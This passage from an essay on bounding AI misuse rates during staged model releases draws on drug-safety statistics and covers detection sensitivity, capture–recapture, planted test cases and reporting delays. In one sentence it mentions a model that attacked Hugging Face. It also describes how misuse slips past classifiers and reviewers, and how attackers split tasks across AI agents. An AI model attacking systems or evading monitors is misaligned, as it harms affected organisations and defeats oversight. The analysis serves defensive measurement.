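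Publicity, by contrast, increases the number of reports. In 2017, New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports of side effects that followed. There were about 6 a month before any news coverage, about 26 a month during newspaper coverage, and 79 a month during coverage on the main television news. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the television items had mentioned, rose from one every two or three months to 24 a month. The government's drug-buying agency maintained that the versions were pharmaceutically identical. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect a medicine to harm them notice more symptoms and blame the medicine for them.

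It is hard to know how much of such a surge is false. During an earlier scare in New Zealand over a reformulated thyroid tablet, the national reporting centre looked at what patients had written. Tatley (2008), in *Eltroxin formulation change reports received by CARM*, found few of the stock phrases expected from people repeating the news, and noted that some doctors had sent blood test results showing low thyroid function. Publicity probably prompts people to report both real cases that they would have kept to themselves and cases that have nothing to do with the drug. A developer whose outside tips triple after a newspaper story can't conclude that misuse has tripled, or that it has stopped when the tips dry up a month later.

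### How a case of misuse gets lost

Most of the evidence about AI misuse is in the developer's own logs, so a developer depends less on voluntary reports than a drug regulator does. The developer can still miss a case at several points, as it could with the fraudster in the earlier example, who used a model to write fake invoice emails and collected money from two companies.

To be detected, a person misusing the model first has to set off an automated flag. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, finds suspicious activity through its own detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. Classifiers do much of the automated work. Anthropic describes them as Claude models that it has prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of violation. A classifier may give a low score to a scam email that politely asks a customer to update a supplier's bank details,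 because it looks much like ordinary business correspondence. Some people also disguise their misuse, so fewer cases are flagged. To find patterns that span many conversations, Anthropic has also used software that summarises conversations in bulk.

If the classifier does flag the fraudster, a person may look at his account. An older Anthropic page, *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, describes thresholds that trigger automatic action or review, with staff deciding the borderline cases. Reviewers will often have too little information to judge. *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, in Tom's Guide, points out that in biology a legitimate scientist and someone who wants a weapon could ask many of the same questions. Similarly, a reviewer may mistake the fraudster for someone who trains accounts departments to spot false invoices.

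If a reviewer bans a user on suspicion, the ban protects the public, but the case can still go unrecorded as misuse. Unless an investigator works out what the user was doing, the account is just one of many that were banned. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, including those of people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country. A developer that bans quickly and investigates rarely could have few confirmed cases despite a great deal of misuse.

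The developer might still learn of the case from an outside tip, but only if one of the two companies notices the loss, suspects an AI model, and either guesses the right developer or tells somebody who can. Miller and colleagues think something similar may explain some of the missing Guillain–Barré reports. The neurologists who treat the disease usually don't give vaccines, so they may not know that the patient has just had one.

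The public sees even less than the developer does. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from eight months of disrupted operations. According to a news report that WDBO carried, Anthropic said that these cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it had picked the most notable and novel. That choice is reasonable, since other companies learn more from a new kind of attack than from another phishing email. But it means that our fraudster would almost certainly not be among the published cases, and a reader can't infer from his absence that he wasn't caught.

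A developer can fail to confirm most misuse even when no single step of its process looks negligent, because the losses at each step multiply. If flags pick up 60% of misusing accounts, reviewers recognise 70% of those, and investigators confirm 70% of what the reviewers pass on, the developer confirms 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29%, of misusing accounts. A few outside tips might raise that to 30%.

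### Putting s into the formula

If the developer finds each case of misuse with probability s, the chance that an account produces a case the developer finds is p × s, where p is the misuse rate. The rule of three therefore limits p × s to 3/n, so the upper limit on p is 3/(n × s).

With 10,000 accounts and a monitoring sensitivity of s = 0.3, the limit rises from 0.03% to 0.1%, or 10,000 misusing accounts among 10 million. This is the same limit that 3,000 perfectly monitored accounts would give.

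| Detection sensitivity, s | 95% upper limit on the misuse rate | Misusing accounts among 10 million | Chance of finding at least one case if the rate is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6,000 | 39% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 26% |
| 0.06 | 0.5% | 50,000 | 6% |

The last row uses the median from Hazell and Shakir's review. It would suit a developer that does no monitoring of its own and relies on people to report misuse, if they did so about as reliably as doctors report side effects of drugs.

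The formula needs one value of s, but a developer will be better at finding some kinds of misuse than others. Suppose it catches 90% of spammers and 5% of people who use the model to plan a break-in. Averaging the two rates could make the limit too low, because even if the developer finds no misuse, all of the misuse could be of the second kind, for which the limit is 3/(10,000 × 0.05), or 0.6%. A developer that wants a single limit for all misuse should use the lowest s among the kinds it cares about. Publishing a separate limit for each kind would be better, because readers could then see that the 0.6% applies to break-ins.

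### Estimating s from two sources

These corrections require at least a rough estimate of s, and the developer can't count the cases it missed. One way to estimate s comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish are in a pond, a biologist catches some, marks them, puts them back and later catches a second batch. If 40% of the second batch are marked, the first catch probably included about 40% of the fish in the pond.

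This method, capture–recapture, works for misuse if the developer has two separate ways of finding it. Suppose its classifiers find 20 cases and outside partners find 15, with 6 on both lists. The classifiers found 6 of the partners' 15 cases, or 40%. If they find 40% of all cases, their 20 cases imply a total of about 50. The two lists together contain 20 + 15 − 6 = 29 different cases, so the share found by either method, the combined s, is 29/50, or 58%, and about 21 cases remain unknown. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six matches. A common approximation puts the total between the 29 already found and about 67.

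Verstraeten, Baughman and colleagues (2001), in *Enhancing vaccine safety surveillance*, did this for VAERS after a rotavirus vaccine turned out to cause intussusception, in which one part of a baby's bowel slides into another. They compared the reports with cases from two research studies that covered the same 19 states and seven months. They matched babies by sex, state, and dates of birth, vaccination and diagnosis. They found 35 matches among 84 cases and estimated that VAERS had captured 47% of all cases.

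The method assumes that the two sources are independent, meaning that a case on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. With misuse, this will often be false, usually in a way that makes the developer's detection look better than it is. Suppose there were really 100 cases, of which 40 were conspicuous and 60 were not. The classifiers find 18 of the conspicuous cases and 2 of the others, and the partners find 13 and 2. Even if the sources are independent within each group, they should have about 6 cases in common, nearly all of them conspicuous. The developer therefore gets the same 20, 15 and 6 as before and again estimates a total of 50, half the true number. The combined s is 29%, but the developer would estimate it at 58%.

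Other problems make the estimate too high by shrinking the overlap between the developer's list and the partners' list. If the developer bans an account as soon as a classifier flags it, the account may never harm anyone outside, and the partners will never hear of it. A partner may also know a criminal by a website while the developer knows him by an email address, and unless somebody connects the two, he counts twice. The developer should also remove from the partners' list any case that it told them about, since those matches don't show how good the partners are at finding misuse.

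The main drawback of capture–recapture is that it relies on the overlap between two lists of cases, so a developer that has found no misuse can't use it. The developer can use an estimate of s from an earlier release, or count something more common, such as refused attempts, and hope that its monitoring finds successful misuse about as well as it finds those attempts. Otherwise it has to create its own cases.

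### Planted test cases

The developer can ask testers to open accounts and misuse the model in prearranged ways, without telling the people who monitor use. It knows how many cases it planted, so it can count how many they missed.

If the monitoring finds all 20 planted cases, s is probably high, but 20 cases are too few to estimate it precisely. The chance of finding all 20 is s^20, which falls to 5% when s is 0.86, so the 95% lower limit on s is about 86%. (The rule of three gives almost the same answer, that at most 3/20, or 15%, are missed.) Putting 0.86 into the formula gives an upper limit on the misuse rate of 0.035% in the running example, barely higher than the limit with perfect monitoring. If the developer finds only 6 of the 20, its best estimate of s is 30%, but the lower limit is about 14%, so a cautious developer would use 14% and report a misuse limit of 0.21%. To show that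 s is above 99%, the developer would need to plant about 300 cases and find every one.

These figures apply only to cases like the planted ones. A test using twenty variations on a phishing email, all written in English by the same two testers, provides very little evidence about whether the monitoring would notice somebody using Portuguese to plan a break-in. This is a more serious weakness than the small sample, because planting more of the same cases would not fix it. The testers could draw on real cases from earlier releases, but these tend to be easy to find, since somebody already found them. Having outsiders design some of the tests would help, as would reporting results separately for each kind of misuse.

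The test should also cover the whole process of finding misuse. A developer that feeds 20 harmful prompts to a classifier and sees 20 flags has tested only the classifier. In the example above, flags picked up 60% of cases but the developer confirmed only 29%, and most of the flagged cases that went unconfirmed were lost at steps done by people. A planted case should therefore begin with an ordinary account and count as found only when an investigator has written it up as misuse. The reviewers should know that tests happen but not which accounts are tests.

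Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran a related test. It checked whether its ordinary safeguards would have stopped its models' attack on Hugging Face, and concluded that they would have. A real incident is more convincing than an invented one, but this was a single incident, it was caused by a model rather than a malicious user, and the test measured prevention rather than detection. By the arithmetic above, one success in one trial puts the lower limit on s at 5%.

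### False alarms

Monitoring should be judged on specificity as well as sensitivity, because a developer could find every case of misuse by flagging every account. Specificity is the share of innocent accounts that the monitoring correctly leaves unflagged. When misuse is rare, false flags can far outnumber real cases even if specificity is very high.

Suppose that 100 of a million accounts misuse the model, and that the monitoring has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%. It flags 90 of the 100 misusers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent accounts (0.1%). About 8% of the flagged accounts are true cases, so reviewers will look at about 11 innocent accounts for every guilty one. If the developer lowers the threshold for flagging, so that sensitivity rises to 95% and specificity drops to 99%, the monitoring catches five more misusers but also flags about 9,000 more innocent accounts.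 Fewer than 1% of the flagged accounts are then true cases.

With the original monitoring and the same rate of misuse, a first stage of 10,000 accounts would have about ten false alarms and, on average, one misuser. When a developer announces that it found nothing, its reviewers have usually looked at about ten flagged accounts and cleared them all. If one of those accounts belonged to the misuser, the reviewer had to distinguish it from about ten false alarms without ever having seen a real case. A developer that reports a clean record should therefore say how many flags it reviewed and how it cleared them. Planted cases help here too, since they give reviewers something to find.

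False alarms are also hard to count. Of the people Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026, about 398,000 appealed, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. That is 11% of appeals, up from 3% in the previous half-year, when it reversed 1,700 out of 52,000. The error rate can't be inferred from the reversals, which are 0.4% of all bans, because nearly everyone who lost an account never appealed. Some were guilty, and some innocent people presumably opened an account with a competitor instead. The number of bans also doesn't show how much misuse there was. Anthropic banned 1.1 million accounts in the second half of 2024, a tenth as many as in the first half of 2026. More users, stricter rules, better detection and more misuse would all have pushed the number up.

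### Learning from the cases that are found

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, made a more careful attempt to learn from detected misuse. They studied 832 of the accounts that Anthropic banned for hacking-related activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing the ones with enough detail to compare against MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage.

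Cases like these are good evidence about what misusers do. Of the 832 accounts, 69% used Claude to develop tools such as malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, or spreading from one computer to others inside a network, and those 54 had some of the highest scores. Defenders could not have learned this from a record with no detected misuse, however large. The accounts also give a minimum for how many people or groups tried to use Claude for hacking that year, which is 832, or somewhat fewer if some had more than one account. They don't give a rate of misuse, because the study doesn't report how many accounts Anthropic had or what share of the hackers it caught.

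The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next six. Guru and colleagues conclude that AI is helping attackers do more dangerous things, though they say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. There was about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half, and about 1.3 for every low-risk one in the second. If the real mix of misusers had stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a higher-risk account, relative to a low-risk one, would have had to rise to about two and a half times its earlier level. That is a large increase for six months, but not absurd for a company that was improving its tools and paying most attention to the dangerous cases. Better investigation could also have raised the scores directly, because an investigator who sees more of what an account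 did may find more reasons to give it points.

Guru and colleagues' second argument is that the techniques also changed, with less phishing and more of the work hackers do once inside a network, such as listing its user accounts. This fits their conclusion, and I expect at least part of the rise is real.

 It comes from the same 832 accounts, however, so a change in detection could have produced it as well.

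The study also suggests that the worst misusers may not be the easiest to find. The highest score went to a group that ran an espionage campaign in 2025 and broke into government systems in several countries. It used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many. The group differed mainly in having built software that let Claude carry out much of the attack by itself. Guru and colleagues note that the type and amount of activity by the highest-risk actors often look ordinary. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers to look for the techniques that go with high scores. This should catch more of the dangerous misusers, but it will also raise the share of high-risk accounts in the next such study, even if the misusers stay the same. To separate better detection from a real change in misuse, Anthropic could keep a copy of its old detection tools, run them on the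 new accounts, and compare only the cases they find with the earlier ones.

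## Allowing for harms that appear late

Even perfect monitoring can't find a case that has not yet left any evidence. For example, someone who joins a release in its last week may plan to misuse the model but have only asked it to fix a spreadsheet so far. The follow-up fraction, f, is the share of eventual cases that have become detectable by the end of the observation period. A developer can raise f just by extending that period, whereas raising the detection sensitivity, s, requires better monitoring.

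### Where the time goes

Up to six delays can separate the day a person gets access from the day the public hears of the misuse. The table gives invented lengths for these delays in the case of the fraudster who sends fake invoices.

| Part of the delay | Length | What the developer can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to use the model | 2 weeks | His requests, which look like anyone else's |
| Preparing the fraud | 4 weeks | Whatever he does with the model, but not the bank account he opens |
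| Acting | 1 week | The emails, if the model writes them |
| Harm occurring | 4 weeks, until the companies pay | Nothing |
| Detection | 6 weeks, until the real supplier asks for its money | Flags in its own logs, but not the companies' suspicions |
| Publication | 4 months | Everything, since it decides when to publish |

If the stage lasts three months and he joins on the first day, a developer that counts assistance can find him by week 7, but one that counts harm will probably find no case during the stage, because the companies pay in week 11 and nobody notices until week 17. f therefore depends on what counts as a case, and it will usually be higher for assistance than for harm.

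Real operations differ in which part takes longest. A man in Bangladesh used Claude to write fake news and built a script to publish the videos on YouTube on a schedule set a month ahead, so the public would see them long after the model was used. By contrast, Anthropic reports that one group of data thieves went from a single stolen access token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A developer that misses the preparation for an attack like that has very little time to catch the attack itself. Anthropic may see the work behind an influence operation before any social media company does, but its visibility "ends once it's live".

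Outsiders learn about misuse even later. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts, and announced the case on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. The company's September 2026 report includes operations that it disrupted as early as December 2025, so some of those cases may have gone unpublished for nine months.

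### A rule designed around delay

Drug regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States agreed in the 1990s on how long people should take a new drug before it is approved. Their guideline, ICH E1, covers drugs that people take for more than six months for conditions that don't threaten their lives. The guideline, which appears in the European Medicines Agency's *Note for Guidance on Population Exposure* (1995), calls for three groups of patients, each smaller than the last and followed for longer.

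About 1,500 people should take the drug in all, many of them only briefly. The regulators don't explain how they arrived at that number, though they wanted their standards to reflect past experience, practicality and the chance of detecting harms of a given frequency. By the rule of three, finding no cases of a harm among 1,500 people rules out a rate above about 1 in 500.

The FDA's *Guideline on the Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995) recommends that 300 to 600 patients take a drug for six months, because most side effects first occur within three to six months. Following them for that long shows whether the common side effects grow or fade, and should reveal delayed ones that affect between 0.5% and 5% of patients. If a delayed side effect affects 0.5% of patients, there is a 95% chance of seeing at least one case among 600 patients and a 78% chance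 among 300.

The regulators say at least 100 patients should take the drug for a year, because some serious harms begin only after six months. If none of the 100 has a serious side effect, the regulators take this as reasonable assurance, by the rule of three, that no more than 3% of patients would have one within a year. They call the choice of 100 "to a large extent a judgement".

The regulators concede that trials of this size will not characterise harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. The trials can also miss late harms that are much more common than that. If a side effect begins after six months and affects 1 patient in 100 by the end of the year, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 patients will have it. The minimum requirements do not cover harms that take longer than a year to appear. The regulators therefore ask for more patients, or longer trials, when animal studies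 or experience with related drugs suggest a late danger. They also allow less evidence before approval when more will be collected afterwards. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients because it required companies to keep monitoring the drug once it was on sale.

A developer could stage a release in the same proportions. Of its 10,000 accounts, 2,000 to 4,000 would have access for six months and about 670 for a year. For misuse that takes up to a year to surface, only those 670 accounts would provide full evidence. Even if perfect monitoring found no misuse among them, the upper limit on the rate of misuse would be 0.45%, or 45,000 accounts among 10 million.

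### Natalizumab

An early count of harms can be far too low, as it was for natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis. In this disease, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres, and natalizumab treats it by keeping immune cells out of the brain. The FDA approved it in 2004 through an accelerated procedure, before its two-year trials had finished. About 7,000 patients with multiple sclerosis received it over the next few months.

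In February 2005, doctors identified three cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML) among people who had taken the drug. PML is an infection of the brain's insulating cells by the JC virus, usually in people with weakened immunity, such as those with HIV (Glenn, Berger and McEntire, 2025, *Natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy*). Two of the patients had multiple sclerosis and one had Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. Two of the three died, according to *Anti-Integrin Therapy for Multiple Sclerosis*, and the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, took the drug off the market that month.

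Researchers then reviewed 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab, for an average of about 18 monthly doses. They found no further cases and put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. Three cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the usual calculation gives a range of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000 for the true figure. The estimate was also based on about a year and a half of treatment, and many patients would want to take the drug for much longer.

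The FDA let natalizumab return in June 2006, with a prominent warning and a registry called TOUCH, in which American doctors and patients must enrol before anyone gets the drug. Only accredited clinics may give it, and they must send monthly reports intended to identify every case of PML. *Multiple sclerosis, natalizumab, and PML* describes the count of cases as relatively complete, partly because other countries also required close monitoring. So s was probably high, and certainly much higher than for ordinary spontaneous reports.

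The early figures after the relaunch looked reassuring. Around three years after the relaunch, when about 52,000 patients had taken the drug, Practical Neurology reported six cases, or about 0.1 per 1,000, far below the estimate from the trials. Discouragingly, all six patients had taken natalizumab alone. Until then, doctors could hope that combining it with interferon was to blame, because the two patients with multiple sclerosis in the original cluster had taken both.

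| Date | Patients treated | Cases of PML | Cases per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2009 | 52,000 | 6 | 0.1 |
| April 2011 | 82,732 | 102 | 1.2 |
| February 2012 | 99,571 | 212 | 2.1 |

Between the last two dates, the number of patients grew by a fifth, while MDedge's count of cases more than doubled. *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* reports 566 confirmed cases by June 2015, or nearly 4 per 1,000. The rate levelled off at a little over 4 per 1,000 in mid-2016, ten years after the relaunch.

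Of the 52,000 patients in the first row, fewer than half had taken the drug for a year, and only 6,800 had taken it for two years or more. *Risk of natalizumab-associated progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy* (Bloomgren et al., 2012) divided patients by length of treatment, by whether they had antibodies to the JC virus, and by whether they had previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system. The risk was highest, at 11.1 per 1,000, among patients who had the antibodies, had previously taken such drugs, and had taken natalizumab for 25 to 48 months. Patients without the antibodies had a risk of 0.09 per 1,000 or less. There were too few data to calculate the risk beyond four years.

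The overall rate of PML was rising mainly because patients were moving into the more dangerous bands of treatment length. As of 2011, the rate within each band appeared to have stayed stable over time. Better recognition of PML by doctors may also have contributed to the rise. Anyone who compared the 2009 rate of 0.1 per 1,000 with the trial estimate and concluded that the drug was safer than feared would have been wrong by a factor of about 40.

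*The TOUCH program and natalizumab* criticises the registry for not requiring doctors to report whether patients had antibodies to the JC virus. Bloomgren and colleagues had blood samples taken before diagnosis for 54 of the 212 patients with PML, and all 54 patients tested positive for the antibodies. A registry that records every case but omits the best predictor can show how large a risk is without showing who faces it. An AI developer could make the same mistake by recording cases of misuse without the date each account gained access.

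### How long drug problems take to surface

Natalizumab's first cases came to light unusually quickly. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017), the study of 222 drugs described earlier, found a median time of 4.2 years from approval to a first safety event. It counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new warnings of the most serious kind, and FDA safety announcements as safety events. Among the drugs that had such an event, a quarter had their first within 2.5 years and another quarter after more than six. For a regulator looking at those drugs 2.5 years after approval, f would therefore have been about 0.25.

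These times include the months or years that doctors and the FDA took to notice a problem and act on it. Drugs that received accelerated approval had safety events at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, and biologics, which are medicines made from living cells, had them at 1.9 times the rate. Natalizumab belongs to both groups.

*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020, of which 36 had a safety action, after a median of 2.2 years. That is a shorter time than Downing and colleagues found, but it doesn't show that dangers are now found sooner, because the more recent study also counted ordinary new warnings on the label, which Downing and colleagues left out.

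### Putting f into the formula

The chance that an account produces a case that the developer finds by the end of the stage is p × s × f. So the upper limit on the misuse rate is 3/(n × s × f).

If all 10,000 accounts join on the first day and the median delay equals the length of the stage, half of the eventual cases will have become detectable by the end of the stage, so f is 0.5. With s at 0.3, the limit doubles from 0.1% to 0.2%, or 20,000 misusing accounts among 10 million. At a misuse rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of finding at least one case falls from 26% to 14%. The developer has to avoid counting the same loss twice. For example, if investigators need a month to confirm a flag, the cases still unconfirmed when the stage ends can lower s or f, but not both.

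Accounts rarely all join on the first day. The next table assumes a six-month stage, a median delay of six months from joining, and a constant weekly chance that a hidden case surfaces.

| When the 10,000 accounts joined | f | Upper limit, with s = 0.3 | Misusing accounts among 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first day | 0.5 | 0.2% | 20,000 |
| At a steady pace throughout | 0.28 | 0.36% | 36,000 |
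| 2,000 on the first day, 8,000 a week before the end | 0.12 | 0.83% | 83,000 |

In the last row, the 8,000 newcomers supply less than a fifth of the evidence. They would supply none if every kind of misuse took at least two weeks to prepare. A developer that admits many users just before announcing its results can truthfully report the larger total, but it has learned almost nothing from the new users.

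Counting account-months instead of accounts fixes only part of this. A thousand accounts watched for one month and 100 accounts watched for ten months both give 1,000 account-months. If misuse takes three months to prepare, the first group can't reveal any.

### Survival analysis and reporting delays

Survival analysis, a set of methods for data on how long it takes until something happens, handles this by grouping evidence by time since joining. Suppose a developer has 2,000 accounts and has watched half of them for three months and half for six. Four of the 2,000 misuse the model in their first three months, a risk of 0.2%. Another four misuse it in their next three months, but only the roughly 1,000 older accounts were watched for that long, so the risk in that period is 0.4%. An account with six months of access therefore has a risk of about 0.6%. Dividing all eight cases by 2,000 accounts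 would give only 0.4%, because it treats the newer accounts as if they had also been watched for six months.

A developer that has found no cases can still allow for delay by publishing how many accounts it has watched for at least one month, three months and six months, with a rule-of-three limit for each. If only 2,000 accounts have reached six months, the limit for misuse that surfaces within six months of joining is about 0.15% before any correction for s. The record contains no data on the seventh month.

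Accounts that leave early complicate the calculation, because an account that the developer closes for non-payment can't later commit fraud. Statisticians call such an exit a competing event. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)*, a summary of a project on side effects in drug trials, recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator whenever follow-up times vary or competing events occur. The simpler Kaplan–Meier method treats everyone who leaves as though they could still have had the event later, which makes the estimated risk too high. In the SAVVY project, the choice of method mattered more than features of the data such as the amount of follow-up.

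Neither method can recover the cases lost when a developer bans accounts without investigating them, because the banned accounts were probably more dangerous than those that stayed. The developer could report the limit twice, once with these bans left out and once with all of them counted as misuse.

A different correction accounts for cases that have happened but have not yet reached the developer. Epidemiologists use it when hospitals report late. If past experience shows that 40% of cases arrive within a month, six known cases from last month suggest an eventual total of about 15. Dividing zero by 0.4 still gives zero, so a developer that has found no cases has to adjust its exposure instead, counting only 40% of last month's accounts. It also has to estimate the 40% from an older release. In a release that began six months ago, no known case can have taken longer than six months to arrive,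 so the delays in the data will look too short.

### How long known misuse has lasted

To choose a value of f, a developer needs to know how long misuse of AI models takes to surface, but there is very little public evidence on this. Anthropic's September 2026 report contains about 40 case studies, but only a handful include a useful duration, and those durations measure different things.

| Operation | Interval | What it measures |
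|---|---|---|
| Attack on about 30 AI companies | About 4 days | One campaign by a group that was already active |
| Data thieves using a victim's access to Claude | About 3 weeks | Use of one stolen key |
| Researcher working on bird flu | Several weeks | Exchanges with Claude |
| Hacker targeting European political groups | A month | The whole campaign |
| Network of about 70 fake news sites | 2 to 3 months | From the creation of its social media accounts to signs of coordination |
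| Developers of a military drone swarm | Several months | From opening their accounts to starting the weapons work |

None of these cleanly measures the time from first access to disruption. The espionage report doesn't either, because it gives no date for the start of the operation. Anthropic says the attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. Before that, the attackers posed as employees of security firms and went unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign.

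Most of the intervals in the table are about a month or less. If the median delay were one month, a six-month stage with everyone present from the start would have an f of about 98%, and the developer could almost ignore the correction. I would not rely on that figure, because the table omits undetected operations, and the longer an operation can run undetected, the more likely it is to be missing. Anthropic also chose its cases for being notable, so they may have lasted longer or shorter than usual.

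The shorter intervals mostly begin when the misuse begins, but f depends on the time since the user gained access. The drone developers, for example, opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 but didn't start the operation until mid-May. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the group and found that eight had done only ordinary freelance work. If a stage had ended in April, an evaluator would have correctly counted all nine as clean on the evidence available.

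Harm can also continue after a ban, so it can last much longer than the time it takes to ban the user. One operator that gave virologists covert access to Claude regained its own access within days of being banned. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service, and because the platform runs on local models, it kept working after Anthropic banned him.

Until better data exist, a developer should calculate the upper limit with several values of f. In the running example with s at 0.3, the limit is 0.11% if f is 0.9, 0.2% if f is 0.5, and 0.4% if f is 0.25. If the decision to widen access would be the same at all three, the uncertainty matters little. Otherwise the developer has a good reason to continue the stage, ideally without adding new accounts, which would dilute it.

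### When the risk itself changes

Using the follow-up fraction means assuming that the misuse was already going to happen and only needed time to appear. But new tools built around a model can also make it more dangerous after the observation period ends, even if the model itself doesn't change.

The spies in the 2025 case built a framework that divided an attack into small tasks and passed them to copies of Claude. It relied overwhelmingly on open-source hacking tools, and most of the custom work went into connecting them. Anthropic warned that this approach could spread quickly. By September 2026, it had found the same approach among every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals. Anyone can now download frameworks, such as PentAGI, that do much of the same work. If the first stage of a release ended before such a framework existed, finding no misuse during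 that stage would be weak evidence about users who have one.

A longer first stage helps only if the tools appear before it ends. The natalizumab researchers could use early patients to predict the risk for later ones because the rate for each range of treatment lengths seemed stable. An AI developer has less reason to expect that a user with six months of access next year will pose the same risk as one with six months today. The developer can record which tools its first users had, repeat its tests when a powerful new one appears, and start a new observation period from that date.

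## Allowing for who is let in

All the limits so far assume that later users will misuse the model about as often as the first ones. But a developer that admits only carefully vetted organisations is trying to choose first users who will misuse it less often than later ones. Drug trials have a milder version of this problem, since doctors prescribe new medicines to many patients whom the trials would have turned away.

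### Patients whom the trials turned away

The drug spironolactone makes the body hold on to potassium. Too much potassium in the blood, or hyperkalaemia, can stop the heart. In 1999, the RALES trial found that spironolactone cut the risk of death by 30% in people with severe heart failure. Serious hyperkalaemia was rare, occurring in 2% of patients on the drug and 1% of those on a placebo. But the researchers had excluded anyone with high potassium or badly damaged kidneys, which are less able to remove it, and they tested everyone else's blood regularly.

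Doctors took up the treatment quickly. In *Rates of Hyperkalemia after Publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004) examined Ontario records for patients over 65 who had recently been in hospital with heart failure and were taking ACE inhibitors, common heart drugs that also raise potassium. Between 1994 and late 2001, spironolactone prescriptions rose from 34 to 149 per 1,000 patients. Hospital admissions for hyperkalaemia (high blood potassium) rose from 2.4 to 11 per 1,000, and associated deaths from 0.3 to 2 per 1,000. The researchers estimated 73 extra deaths in hospital in 2001 alone.

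The trial's findings were correct for the patients it studied. Those in Ontario were generally older, some probably had weaker kidneys, and their doctors may have tested their blood less often. The care patients received seems to have mattered too. In Tayside, Scotland, prescriptions also rose after the trial, but *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* (Wei, Struthers and colleagues, 2010) reports no matching rise in hospital admissions. It suggests that doctors there were monitoring patients more carefully.

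Researchers running drug trials usually exclude frail patients to protect them, which also lowers the rate of side effects in the trial. A developer that vets its users excludes people because they might misuse the model, and misuse is what it wants to count. The first users are therefore likely to differ from later users more than participants in most drug trials differ from later patients.

### The previews of GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon

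Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. OpenAI and Google later did the same, each with a new flagship model in 2026, and their restrictions both lasted 13 days.

OpenAI's preview began on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company gave Sol and two smaller models to a few trusted partners and told the US government who the partners were. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that officials also approved the partners. OpenAI opened the models to the public on 9 July. Quartz (2026) reported that the Trump administration had approved the wider release, but a White House official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) denied that companies need any such permission.

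OpenAI treated all three models as highly capable in hacking and in biology and chemistry, and gave them several layers of safeguards. It trained them to refuse prohibited hacking requests, including disguised ones. Classifiers checked each answer for hacking or biological misuse as the model generated it. In riskier cases, the system could pause the answer while a larger model checked the conversation, and withhold anything prohibited before the user saw it. A flag could also lead to a review of the account's other conversations.

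OpenAI wanted to learn whether these safeguards constrained misuse and whether honest users could still do their normal work. Trusted partners could readily show how often the safeguards got in the way, but they were much less useful for testing whether the safeguards stopped misuse, because presumably few of them attempted any. To test that, OpenAI relied mostly on red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on a standard AI chip, to search for universal jailbreaks, which are ways around the safeguards that work for many different requests. Outside experts also attacked the safeguards and were to continue during the preview.

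Google announced on 30 September that it was restricting access to Argon (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Digital Journal, 2026). Argon's first users came from the Fairwind Program, which Google had launched four weeks earlier. The program had more than 650 partners at launch, including governments, operators of critical infrastructure and large technology platforms (Flynn, *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, 2026). Google gave Argon to "a set" of trusted defenders, so far fewer partners may have received it.

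Google DeepMind checks the security history and ethical record of organisations that apply to the programme. Partners may give access only to their own security teams, and may not share or resell it. Partners must also use phishing-resistant logins and track how employees use the model.

Google relied heavily on these rules because it planned to give the defenders a version of Argon without its guardrails against hacking, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026). Before the public release, Google was strengthening its safeguards against misuse for hacking and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also used monitors that follow the model's reasoning and actions and can stop the model partway through a task. *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* (Kanchwala) reported that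 Google would use feedback from the first group to refine the safeguards.

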